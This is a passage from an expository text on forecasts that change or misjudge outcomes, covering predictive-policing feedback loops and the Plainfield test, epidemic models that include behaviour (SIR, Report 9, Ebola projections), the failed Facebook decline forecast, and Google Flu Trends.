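Starting from an even split, B gets 52.4% of new balls, which is the correct share. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the visits, and its share of new balls rises to 54.8%. When B has 54.8% of the balls, it gets 57.1% of new ones. B's share of new balls is always larger than its current share, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B. If the areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so an old imbalance in the records may never correct itself.

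The shift toward B can take a very long time. With rates of 10% and 11% and an even start, B would have only about 65% of the patrols by the time its number of balls had grown a thousandfold. But police software discards old records, which keeps the urn small, and a small urn shifts toward one area much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used the Oakland estimates for the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. Patrolling in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

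The proposed correction is to delete some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of visits go to A, the police delete each crime discovered there with a probability of 90%, and each crime discovered in B with a probability of 10%. Suppose a visit to either area has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Over 100 days, an officer finds on average nine crimes in A and one in B. After the deletions, each area has an average of 0.9 left, so the records no longer show more crime in A. Pollsters similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to end up in the sample.

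When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm in this way, its forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it. The method requires a department to know which records came from patrols. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in one area than in another, the correction will not remove the resulting difference in recorded crime.

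### Reported crime

PredPol's defenders objected that the Oakland simulation did not match how the software was used. Oakland did not use it, and departments did not normally use it for drug crime. In *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*, published in The Appeal, Lum and Isaac write that the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called their study hypothetical for these reasons. The company's chief executive told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that PredPol left out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good defense of the product, but it also accepts Lum and Isaac's point about the data.

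Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records included incidents without an arrest, much like the data PredPol used. She added that reports from the public are also an uneven sample of crime, because people call the police more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with the health survey. No such survey exists for burglary in a single city's neighbourhoods.

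Ensign and colleagues also calculated how reports from the public change the urn. Reports arrive from both areas wherever the officer is, so they keep adding balls for the neglected area. The formula gives these results when discoveries and reports count equally and both follow the true crime rate.

| Crime rates in the two areas | Correct share of patrols for the busier area | Discoveries only | Half discoveries, half reports |
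|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% of visits | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, 2.82 and 3.69 incidents a day | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, 2.36 and 3.69 incidents a day | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Reports from the public greatly weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. The error grows as the areas differ more, but forecasts are useful to the police only if areas differ. Nearly all burglary records begin with a victim's call, so the urn model implies a small distortion for burglary. Uneven reporting remains a problem, which the correction does not address.

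Brantingham and colleagues looked for bias in the arrests made during the Los Angeles trials. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the model's map and days with the analyst's map. Total arrests in each division were the same or slightly lower on the model's days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the model's boxes as inside the analyst's, but the model's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the model's boxes in the third.

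This is useful evidence against the fear that the software would make policing more biased than the analysts' maps already did. The paper acknowledges that it cannot show either method was unbiased, and it had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The comparison also could not have detected a runaway loop, because the model and the analysts took turns within the same divisions and worked from the same crime records, so any distortion that patrols introduced would have reached both. The paper says pessimism might be warranted if departments gave such software data on arrests or discretionary offences.

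### Plainfield's unused forecasts

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup, an investigative technology news organisation, obtained the company's forecasts for 38 American jurisdictions and asked the police for records of which flagged places officers had visited. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough for the test described in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Between 25 February and 18 December 2018 the software produced 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield, each for one kind of crime in one box during one shift of just under 12 hours. The reporters excluded the 129 forecasts whose boxes officers had visited and compared the remaining 23,631 with crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the right kind.

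Deterrence cannot explain so few matches, because officers had not gone to those boxes. Plainfield officials said that they never used the software to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. Even if each visit had prevented the forecast crime, fewer than 1% of all the forecasts would have been right. The city had in effect run a silent test by accident. It paid $20,500 for the first year's subscription.

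The success rate makes the software look worse than it was, though, because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant kinds in those ten months. At 80 forecasts a day, even software that predicted every one of them, each in a separate box, would have been wrong more than 98% of the time. In the Los Angeles silent test, about one box in a hundred contained a crime, but Southwest had more than eight target crimes a day and only 40 boxes. The software predicted 34 of Plainfield's 336 crimes, or 10%. That is a higher share than the model predicted in Southwest, but Plainfield is less than half the size, so the boxes covered a larger share of its area.

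A fairer comparison is with chance. The software put its boxes in about 360 different places over the period. At any moment, an average of about 16 boxes were active for burglary and nine for robbery and aggravated assault, which the company forecast as a single category. If every crime had happened in one of the 360 places and the software had picked among them at random, it would have predicted about 4.4% of burglaries, or five of the 116, and 2.5% of robberies and assaults, or three or four of the 139. Some crimes happened elsewhere, so random picks would have predicted even fewer.

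Chance could easily explain the eight burglaries the software correctly predicted, but not the 20 robberies and assaults. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That is about right for burglary, the crime Mohler's team first developed the model to predict, but too harsh for robbery and assault.

Random guessing is an easy standard to beat because crime is heavily concentrated. One study The Markup cites found that half of Seattle's reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of its blocks. An officer who knows the town could probably predict violent crime as well as the software does. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, who had used the product, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions themselves. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, the company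 warned her department, after it complained, that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

Individual successes are still easy to find. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted location and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. A captain there said he was not familiar with that robbery and did not believe the department had used the software often, if at all. The software's forecasts matched 20 robberies and assaults in ten months, so a few such stories are to be expected.

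### Place-based forecasting by 2026

In 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica, the company that had made the aftershock model famous, would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. It already owned HunchLab, a competing forecasting product it had bought in 2018, so place-based forecasting continued after Geolitica closed.

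Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to tell whether it reduced crime. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of a different model, built by the police themselves, and found no meaningful drop in property crime. A systematic review in 2024 screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strictest standard of evidence, according to *What Works in American Policing*, a 2026 series by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The institute also reports that by July 2026 departments had largely given up stand-alone forecasting products, and forecasting had moved into larger systems that combine cameras, gunshot detectors and crime records under names like "real-time intelligence". Outsiders will find it harder to repeat the Plainfield test on those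 systems, because the forecasts no longer come as a separate list of boxes to compare with crime reports.

Few laws limit forecasts about places. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in 2020. In 2024 some members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding such tools until recipients could show that they would not use them to discriminate. American courts have only begun to consider whether a forecast can help justify stopping somebody. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. The ban does not cover the kind of forecast that Los Angeles tested, because a map of the blocks where burglary is most likely does not profile anyone.

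## Epidemic forecasts and people who change their behaviour

Most epidemic forecasters use an older kind of model than self-exciting processes like the ETAS model, and it counts people instead of events. It divides a population into people who can still catch a disease (susceptible), people who have it and can pass it on (infected) and people who have had it and are now immune (recovered). Epidemiologists call it the SIR model, and other researchers have used the same equations to model the growth of social networks.

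### How a forecast can change the peak

Let s be the susceptible share of the population and i the infected share. Each day,

new infections = β × s × i

recoveries = γ × i

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect in a day if everybody were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. With β at 0.2 and γ at 0.1, on average an infection lasts ten days and the first case infects two people. The ratio β/γ, which is 2 in this example, is the basic reproduction number, R₀. Many models add an "exposed" compartment for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on, which turns SIR into SEIR.

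As immunity builds up, each case infects only R₀ × s others, and the number of infected people peaks when that product falls to 1. With an R₀ of 2, this happens once half the population has caught the disease. The two equations also give the share infected at the peak:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R₀) / R₀

For an R₀ of 2, the model predicts a peak of 15% of the population infected at once. Suppose a health agency announces this, and everybody cuts their contacts by a quarter throughout the epidemic. R₀ falls to 1.5 and the peak to 6%. The model described the disease correctly, but the forecast was more than double the actual peak because people reacted to it.

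If people cut their contacts in proportion to the announced peak, a forecast of 6% would lead to a cut of only 10% and a peak of about 12%. A forecast of about 9.7% would come true, because people would cut contacts by 16%, which would lower R₀ to 1.68 and produce that peak. Such a forecast exists because the actual peak changes without jumps as the announced one rises. As in the traffic example, the agency could not find it in past records.

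### AIDS and the symmetric curve

In 1990 the epidemiologists Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir forecast the American AIDS epidemic using Farr's law, an observation from 1840 that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically, roughly along a bell curve. They fitted the curve to the annual counts from 1982, when there were 920 cases, to 1987, when there were 19,333. They did not divide the population into compartments or model contacts between people.

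On a bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's falls by the same proportion every year. "Farr's Law Applied to AIDS Projections" (1990) assumed that the slowing growth of AIDS in the United States would follow this pattern until the epidemic faded. In its projection, cases rose by 14% in 1988, then fell by 2% in 1989 and 15% in 1990, so the ratios were 1.14, 0.98 and 0.85, each about 86% of the last. The paper projected about 200,000 cases in total and a low point by the mid-1990s, but the country had counted more than 500,000 by the end of 1995.

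The forecast was wrong because its mechanism was wrong, not because people reacted to it. AIDS usually appears years after infection, and a curve drawn through six annual counts contains no information about who is already infected. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, an article on AIDS projections, describes a method that estimates each year's cases from earlier infections and the time the disease takes to appear.

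The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), by contrast, made projections that started too high and came down over four rounds to meet the reported numbers. Simple extrapolations of the trend were also too high, apparently because new infections among gay men had dropped sharply from 1983–85. Those men were reacting to the disease rather than to the official projections, which first came out in 1986.

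In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's COVID-19 model, which influenced American state and national policy, also assumed a symmetric curve at first, with deaths falling as fast as they had risen. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) found in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* that deaths fell much more slowly in many states.

### Ebola and the conditional projection

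In September 2014, when Ebola was spreading in West Africa, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which projected how the outbreak would grow in Liberia and Sierra Leone. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases, "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior".

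CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared projected Ebola cases with reported ones. The projection for Liberia was about 226,000 cases by 27 December 2014, but the country had reported 8,012 by that date.

Unlike a forecast, which the outcome can prove wrong, a conditional projection states what would happen if certain assumptions held, so the outcome tests it only if they did. The assumptions behind the CDC's projection for Liberia did not hold. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lists what had changed since August: new treatment units, home care kits, and community education that altered behaviour. The agency had wanted the projection to prompt such changes. According to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*, the CDC's director told reporters on the day of its release that a surge of effort "can break the back of the epidemic". It is hard to say how much of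 the surge the projection caused, because President Obama had announced a week earlier that he was sending troops to help build treatment units, though his officials may have seen the numbers in advance.

Avoiding a projected outcome therefore does not refute the projection, but exceeding it can. Sierra Leone had reported 9,409 cases by 27 December, against a projection of about 7,600. If the response there prevented any cases, there would have been even more without it, so the projection was too low even on its own assumptions. The only other explanation is that health workers had become better at finding cases, which would have raised the reported total. Liberia's result is less informative. The response accounts for some of the gap between the projected 226,000 cases and the reported 8,012, and a projected growth rate too steep to last may account for some of it, but the totals don't show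 how much each contributed.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a stylised COVID-19 example to show why it is useful to make a forecast conditional on what people do. In the example, an outbreak happens only if people do nothing. A forecast of an outbreak is false because people act on it, and a forecast of no outbreak is false because nobody acts. The conditional forecast "an outbreak if nobody acts, none if people do" is true whatever people choose. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action named in the condition. A projection for "schools closed" does not meet this requirement if it also leads people to stop visiting their friends.

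The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, launched in December 2020, works only with projections of this kind. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, the hub's teams had completed 16 rounds, usually varying two assumptions at a time, such as vaccination rates and the arrival of a new variant. These projections can be scored for the weeks when the real epidemic resembles one of the scenarios. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated variants emerged.

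### Report 9

The most influential projection of the Covid-19 pandemic was Report 9, published by Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. It simulated individuals meeting at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Report 9 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, which it called unlikely.

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, trace how it may have altered the epidemic it described. The first way was through scientific advice. Early in March the government's advisory group, SAGE, was listing options without recommending any. It discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it gave a single recommendation, to close schools at once. One of the paper's graphs set the projected demand for critical care beds against the number available,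 and some members may not have grasped the size of the gap until they saw it.

The second way was through policy. The government dropped its strategy of mitigation and within days had adopted almost all the measures the Imperial team recommended. Critics later compared the projected deaths with the much smaller actual number and called the model too pessimistic. van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the projection was conditional, and so not self-defeating. The model influenced which of its own scenarios the country followed, but this did not change the accuracy of the others. They add that the model's reputation for pessimism may have made ministers less willing to order a short lockdown that SAGE urged in autumn 2020.

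The third way, which they call more speculative, is that the projections changed individuals' behaviour directly. This would undermine even a conditional projection. The Imperial model's results depend heavily on how much contact it assumes remains under social distancing. If people who have seen the projections distance themselves more than assumed, the scenario for the chosen policy will also be wrong.

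Van Basshuysen and colleagues conclude from this that a pandemic model can succeed in two ways, by predicting an epidemic and by changing its course. The obvious danger is that modellers will exaggerate in a good cause. LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021), a summary by one of the four researchers, argues that judgements about which effects are desirable should play no part in designing a model, only in evaluating it afterwards. That helps, but a modeller who expects such an evaluation can design the model with it in mind.

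### Reaction to the disease and reaction to the forecast

People in many places cut their contacts before governments told them to, which shows that they were reacting to something but not what it was. It could have been news from Italy, a neighbour in hospital, rising case counts or a projection. The effect of Report 9 is also hard to separate by date, because the British government announced its new measures on 16 March, the day the report came out, according to *Report 10*, a survey of the British public by Atchison, Bowman and colleagues (2020).

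To isolate a forecast's effect, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others while the disease stays the same for everyone. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues did this online with 2,549 residents of California and New York in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (2022). Participants rated the risks of COVID-19 on a seven-point scale before and after seeing a randomly chosen chart of deaths in their state.

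In the October 2020 experiment, a chart without a forecast raised the average rating by 0.13, and a chart with six models' forecasts produced the same increase. In the December experiment, the chart raised the rating by 0.21 without the forecasts and by 0.41 with them. Charts whose past data sloped upwards caused more alarm than flat ones. The researchers did not measure behaviour.

A more alarming forecast can make people less cautious. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues randomly showed people either the upper or the lower end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was. Those who believed it was more infectious were less willing to take precautions. This can be reasonable. Suppose someone can halve their risky encounters from ten to five. If each encounter carries a 5% chance of infection, this lowers their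 total risk from 40% to 23%. If each carries a 50% chance, it lowers the risk only from 99.9% to 97%, which hardly seems worth the trouble. If this effect dominated, a frightening forecast would be self-fulfilling.

People's stated willingness to act is also a poor guide to what they do. In a Danish trial early in the pandemic, Falco and Zaccagni (2021, *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic*) sent people reminders to stay at home and later asked what they had done. Reminders that stressed the danger to recipients and their families strengthened people's intentions to stay at home, but only those in poor health then did so significantly more.

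Randomised studies show that forecasts and expert estimates can shift beliefs and intentions modestly, though not always in the expected direction. There seems to be no trial that gave a forecast to some towns and not others and then counted infections. Such a trial would be difficult because both infections and news spread between towns.

### Contacts that fall as deaths rise

The evidence that people respond to the disease itself is much stronger, and modellers can write that response into the equations. Weitz and colleagues did so by dividing the rate of new infections by a term that grows with daily deaths:

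new infections = β × s × i / (1 + (δ/δ꜀)ᵏ)

Here δ is the current number of deaths per day, δ꜀ is the number at which people's caution halves transmission, and k sets how abruptly they respond. When deaths rise people meet less, and when deaths fall they relax, so the epidemic settles near a level where each case replaces itself:

plateau = δ꜀ × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

In a population of 10 million with an R₀ of 3, a δ꜀ of 50 and a k of 2, the plateau is about 71 deaths a day. If 1% of infections are fatal, that means about 7,100 infections a day. At that rate, it would take about two and a half years to infect two thirds of the population, the point at which an uncontrolled epidemic would peak. Passing a first peak is therefore little evidence that the population is safe. When deaths come weeks after infection, people respond late and the plateau turns into waves.

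The model explained the long plateaus in American deaths, but it did not match data on people's movements. In most of the 17 states that Weitz and colleagues examined, phone data showed people moving about more before deaths had peaked, whereas the model implied that they would wait until deaths fell. The model reproduced the pattern when they added fatigue and lasting precautions such as masks. They offered this only as a proof of concept, and a model with more adjustable parts can be expected to fit better.

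### Accuracy at turning points

Most forecasters who published during the pandemic left such responses out of their models. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead and collected by the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

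During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasters' 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. Forecasts were generally too low while cases rose and too high while they fell, and confident forecasts of a further rise were most common at the peak. At the state level, only seven teams beat a baseline that repeated the latest week's count with a wide margin of error. The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021.

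Human reactions do not explain all of these errors, because influenza forecasts have the same weakness. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that accuracy dropped when hospital admissions were rising or changing direction, although an ordinary flu season does little to change people's habits. New variants and late reports also made COVID-19 cases hard to predict. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were more accurate because reported cases gave early warning.

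Knowing how people respond can still help forecasters. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers early 2021, describes a rare exception in which two detailed simulations predicted a downturn in Polish cases. The modellers had drawn on the effects of earlier restrictions there.

### Behaviour built into the forecast

Models that include behaviour have multiplied since, but they are usually tested on how well they fit past waves, which is easier than forecasting. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) reports that a model without behaviour fitted New York City's first wave reasonably well but failed on the second. That is a good reason to doubt the simpler model, but fitting past waves does not show that a model with behaviour can predict the next one. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026),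 in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, cite a review of COVID-19 models that include behaviour, which found that only a quarter had been used to make forecasts that were then compared with what happened.

Hong and colleagues did make that comparison. In their model, a share x of the population follows distancing advice, and transmission is proportional to 1 − x. The share grows when following the advice has a higher payoff than ignoring it, which depends on how many people are infected and how many others comply. They estimated the payoffs from 120 days of hospital data in each of four states, then forecast the next 60 and 90 days. The table gives the typical forecast error, in infected people per 10,000 residents.

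| State | 60 days, with behaviour | 60 days, without | 90 days, with behaviour | 90 days, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 9.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| Arizona | 5.1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| California | 3.9 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Colorado | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Adding behaviour to the model cut the error by 31–56% in three states but did not help in Colorado, where the seasons alone were enough to produce the next wave. The comparison somewhat favours the behavioural model, because it also had four parameters fitted to each state's recent data, while the standard model took its parameters from the literature. Some of the gain may come from that fitting. The estimated payoffs also changed as the training period lengthened, and in California they changed enough to imply a different kind of epidemic, so they are probably not fixed traits of a population.

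Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, used language models instead of a formula to predict how people would change their contacts. They gave the models diaries in which French people had listed their contacts before the pandemic, and asked which contacts each person would keep under a given week's rules and case numbers. They used the answers to set the contact rates in an epidemic model, then gave its results to the language models for the following week.

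They tested this on hospital admissions in autumn 2020, forecasting up to four weeks ahead from 13 successive weeks. The method scored 1,298 on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and missed outcomes, so lower is better. The same epidemic model with contact rates based on phone mobility scored 2,443, though it had to hold those rates fixed because future mobility was unknown. For forecasts one week ahead, a standard statistical method did as well as theirs. The worst errors came in October, just before the second national lockdown, when the method assumed the old rules would continue. It predicted up to 1.5 times as many contacts as it estimated once it was given the new rules.

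The language models were trained on text written after 2020, so they may have picked up information about what happened that autumn. They failed to predict the lockdown, which suggests that they did not simply reproduce what happened, but only forecasts of future epidemics can rule out the use of such information.

In both 2026 models, people react to infections or official rules, and neither model has a term for a published forecast. The tests didn't need one because they used past records, as the Los Angeles burglary test did.

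## An epidemic model applied to Facebook, and flu estimates made from web searches

Some forecasts about people fail for reasons that have little to do with how people react to them. In January 2014 two graduate students at Princeton University forecast that Facebook would soon lose most of its users, but it kept growing. A year earlier, Google's estimates of influenza in the United States were more than double the official figure. Most of the evidence points to other causes than people's reactions, although the wide coverage of both failures makes reaction a tempting explanation.

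### Leaving a network by contact

Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, adapted the SIR model of epidemics. They treated potential users of a social network as susceptible and current users as infected. Former users counted as recovered, along with people who refused to join. People join through contact with users, much as they catch a disease. In the standard model patients recover at a fixed rate, but nobody joins a network planning to leave after a set time. Cannarella and Spechler therefore assumed that users leave through contact with people who have already left:

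new users = β × s × i

departures = ν × i × r

Here s, i and r are the shares of potential users, users and leavers, β sets how readily people join, and ν sets how readily they leave. If r started at zero, nobody would ever leave, so the model has to begin with a few people who have left or refuse to join.

They first tried the model on MySpace, which peaked in 2008 and had faded by 2011. User records were hard to obtain, so they used the weekly volume of Google searches for "MySpace" instead. The new equations cut the squared error by about 75% compared with the standard SIR model, though they also had an extra adjustable number.

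Google searches for "Facebook" had begun to fall in 2013, and Cannarella and Spechler fitted the same equations to them. The best fit had a β of 0.034 and a ν of 0.050 per week. With those values, almost every potential user has joined by the peak. The number of people who have left is small at first but doubles roughly every 14 weeks. Once many have left, the number of users halves about as fast. The fitted curve fell to 20% of its peak around January 2015, and curves that fitted up to 15% worse reached that level between July 2014 and February 2016. Cannarella and Spechler nevertheless concluded that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017, and newspapers repeated the later date.

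### Facebook's reply and its user counts

Three of Facebook's data scientists, Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor, answered with a parody on 23 January, a day after the forecast made the news. Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* quotes it at length. The three showed that a university's enrolment correlates with Google searches for its name, then extended the downward trend in searches for Princeton to predict that it would lose half its students by 2018 and the rest by 2021. They used the same method on falling searches for "air" to predict that the planet would have none left by 2060.

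The joke mocked the use of searches to measure something else and did not address the contact equations. It gave no figures for Facebook's users, although the company, now called Meta, already published them. Facebook had 1.19 billion monthly active users in September 2013, 18% more than a year before. Cannarella and Spechler had preferred searches to membership data because registered members may be inactive. That is a fair objection to counting accounts, but Facebook's figures counted active users, and the number of daily users had risen 25% over the same year.

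Searches for Facebook could fall while use rose because people had changed how they got to the site. In Facebook's early days, many users reached it by typing its name into Google, according to Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014). People who open the app on a phone don't need to search for it. Meta counted 945 million monthly mobile users in December 2013, up 39% in a year.

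Cannarella and Spechler had already seen a sign that the measure was unreliable. Searches for "Facebook" jumped by about 20% in under a week in October 2012, which they attributed to an update of Google's search algorithm. They removed the jump by multiplying all later figures by 0.804. The correction was reasonable, but if a change at Google could cause that jump, another could make searches fall even though no users had left.

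The forecast soon proved wrong. Facebook reported 1.39 billion monthly users for December 2014, around the time the best fit predicted it would be at a fifth of its peak. Facebook (2018) reported 2.13 billion for December 2017, the end of the forecast period, more than eight times what an 80% loss from the 2013 level would have left. The company counts its own users and benefits from a high figure, but no plausible exaggeration would explain a gap that large.

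Meta (2024) last gave a monthly count for Facebook alone for December 2023, when it had 3.07 billion users. The company has since reported mainly on its apps as a group, which had 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Facebook itself still had more than 2 billion daily users. Outsiders would therefore notice a collapse, but they could miss a slow decline since 2023.

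### A decline built into the equations

Even with perfect data on users, the model could only have forecast that Facebook would eventually decline, because leavers never return and r keeps rising as long as anybody still uses the network. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledge that under their model every network eventually declines, so fitting it to Facebook could show only when the decline would come.

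The data hardly constrained the timing of the collapse either. In the best fit, the collapse grows from leavers and refusers who made up about two in every million potential users in 2004. In the early-decline curve they made up one in a billion, or about seven people if the population is the whole world, and in the late-decline curve one in 2,400. The largest of these shares is almost 400,000 times the smallest, but all three curves fitted the search data about equally well because only the last year of data showed any decline.

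Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, proved that the original equations always end with every user gone. They then let people who had left become open to joining again at a rate α. With this change, the long-run share of users settles at α/ν, or at 100% if α is larger than ν. With the ν from the Facebook fit, a network whose leavers became open again at 1% a week would keep 20% of its potential users, and at 2.5% a week it would keep half. In their simulations, curves with different values of α were almost identical during the growth phase and separated only near the peak. Years of growth data are therefore almost no help in predicting how many users a network will keep.

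Cannarella and Spechler chose MySpace because it had both risen and collapsed, so it could not show whether other networks might level off instead. A model in which people leave through contact with others may still describe some collapses. Cooney and colleagues cite a study of Japan, where Facebook displaced a local network called Mixi. The study treated Facebook's users as the "recovered" group and found that the contact model fitted better than the standard one. In that study's model, people leave for a particular rival, but the Facebook forecast did not include one.

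The equations also treat β and ν as constants, but a company can change both by changing its product. In late 2017 Facebook began making changes that included showing fewer viral videos, and these cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes per daily user. Facebook reduced that time deliberately, but it has more often tried to increase it. In July 2026 Meta reported that time spent on Facebook videos had risen 9% in a year, and credited better ranking for the rise in the United States and Canada.

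### Looking for a reaction at Facebook

The forecast was public and might have been self-fulfilling. If people leave because others have left, as the model assumes, then reading that 80% will leave should lead some of them to quit. The forecast might also have been self-defeating if it had alarmed executives into improving the product. Evidence of either reaction could include a sudden change in user counts after 22 January 2014, different behaviour among people who had read the news, or company records linking a decision to the forecast.

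The public counts show no such break. Monthly users grew by 16% in 2013 and 13% in 2014, a modest slowdown for a network that already had over a billion members. A week after the forecast made the news, Chapman (2014), in *Facebook shares leap with profit jump*, reported that membership had grown and the shares had risen sharply, although the membership figures covered the months before the forecast. Nobody seems to have compared people who read about the forecast with other users, and no public record links a product change to the paper.

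The timing is better evidence, because the forecast was already wrong before anyone outside Princeton could react to it. In the model, Facebook's decline began in 2013, but the number of users rose throughout that year.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends also used searches to stand in for something harder to count. Its aim, according to Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013), in *Google Disease Trends*, was to estimate the current level of flu each day, two weeks before the official figures came out. The official figure it tried to match was the CDC's estimate of the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes how Google built the first version in 2008. The company tested 50 million common search queries against the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best. It then fitted a straight line:

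log odds of a flu-like visit = a + b × log odds of a flu-related search

The log odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants fitted to past seasons. Suppose b is 1 and the current estimate is 4% of visits. If worried but healthy people double the number of flu searches, the estimate rises to 7.7% even though no more people are ill.

The choice of queries was a weakness from the start. Google had only 1,152 data points from the CDC to compare with 50 million candidate queries, so many queries would match by luck or because they share a season with flu. The engineers had to throw out searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. A model that partly tracks winter will miss flu at other times of year, and in 2009 Google's model missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic. Google fitted a new version that September, and *Assessing Google Flu Trends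 Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared it with the original.

The new version overestimated instead. For the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*. It also put that season's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

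### News coverage and the search engine

Google's engineers blamed heavy press coverage of a severe season, which they concluded had led people to search for flu terms over an extended period. The same thing happened in early 2020. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found that flu searches peaked along with searches for COVID-19, while the CDC's reports of flu-like illness showed no matching peak.

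Coverage of one bad winter can't explain most of the error, though. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, including most of two summers, and they overestimated flu levels in the 2011–12 season by more than half. Earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu had no comparable effect.

Changes to Google's search engine are a better candidate for explaining the lasting part of the error. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, so somebody who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. From February 2012 it returned possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough, which could lead them to search for how to tell flu from a cold. Searches on both topics rose and fell with the errors in the flu estimates, and the first change came about two months before the long run of overestimates. The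 evidence is circumstantial, and Google never published its 45 queries, so outsiders could not test the explanation directly. Google could have tested it by showing the suggestions to some users and not others and comparing what they searched for next.

News and search suggestions changed what people typed without a matching change in flu, much as patrols can raise recorded drug crime without any change in drug use. The flu estimates were still calculated from the link between searches and illness in the fitting data, even though that link no longer held.

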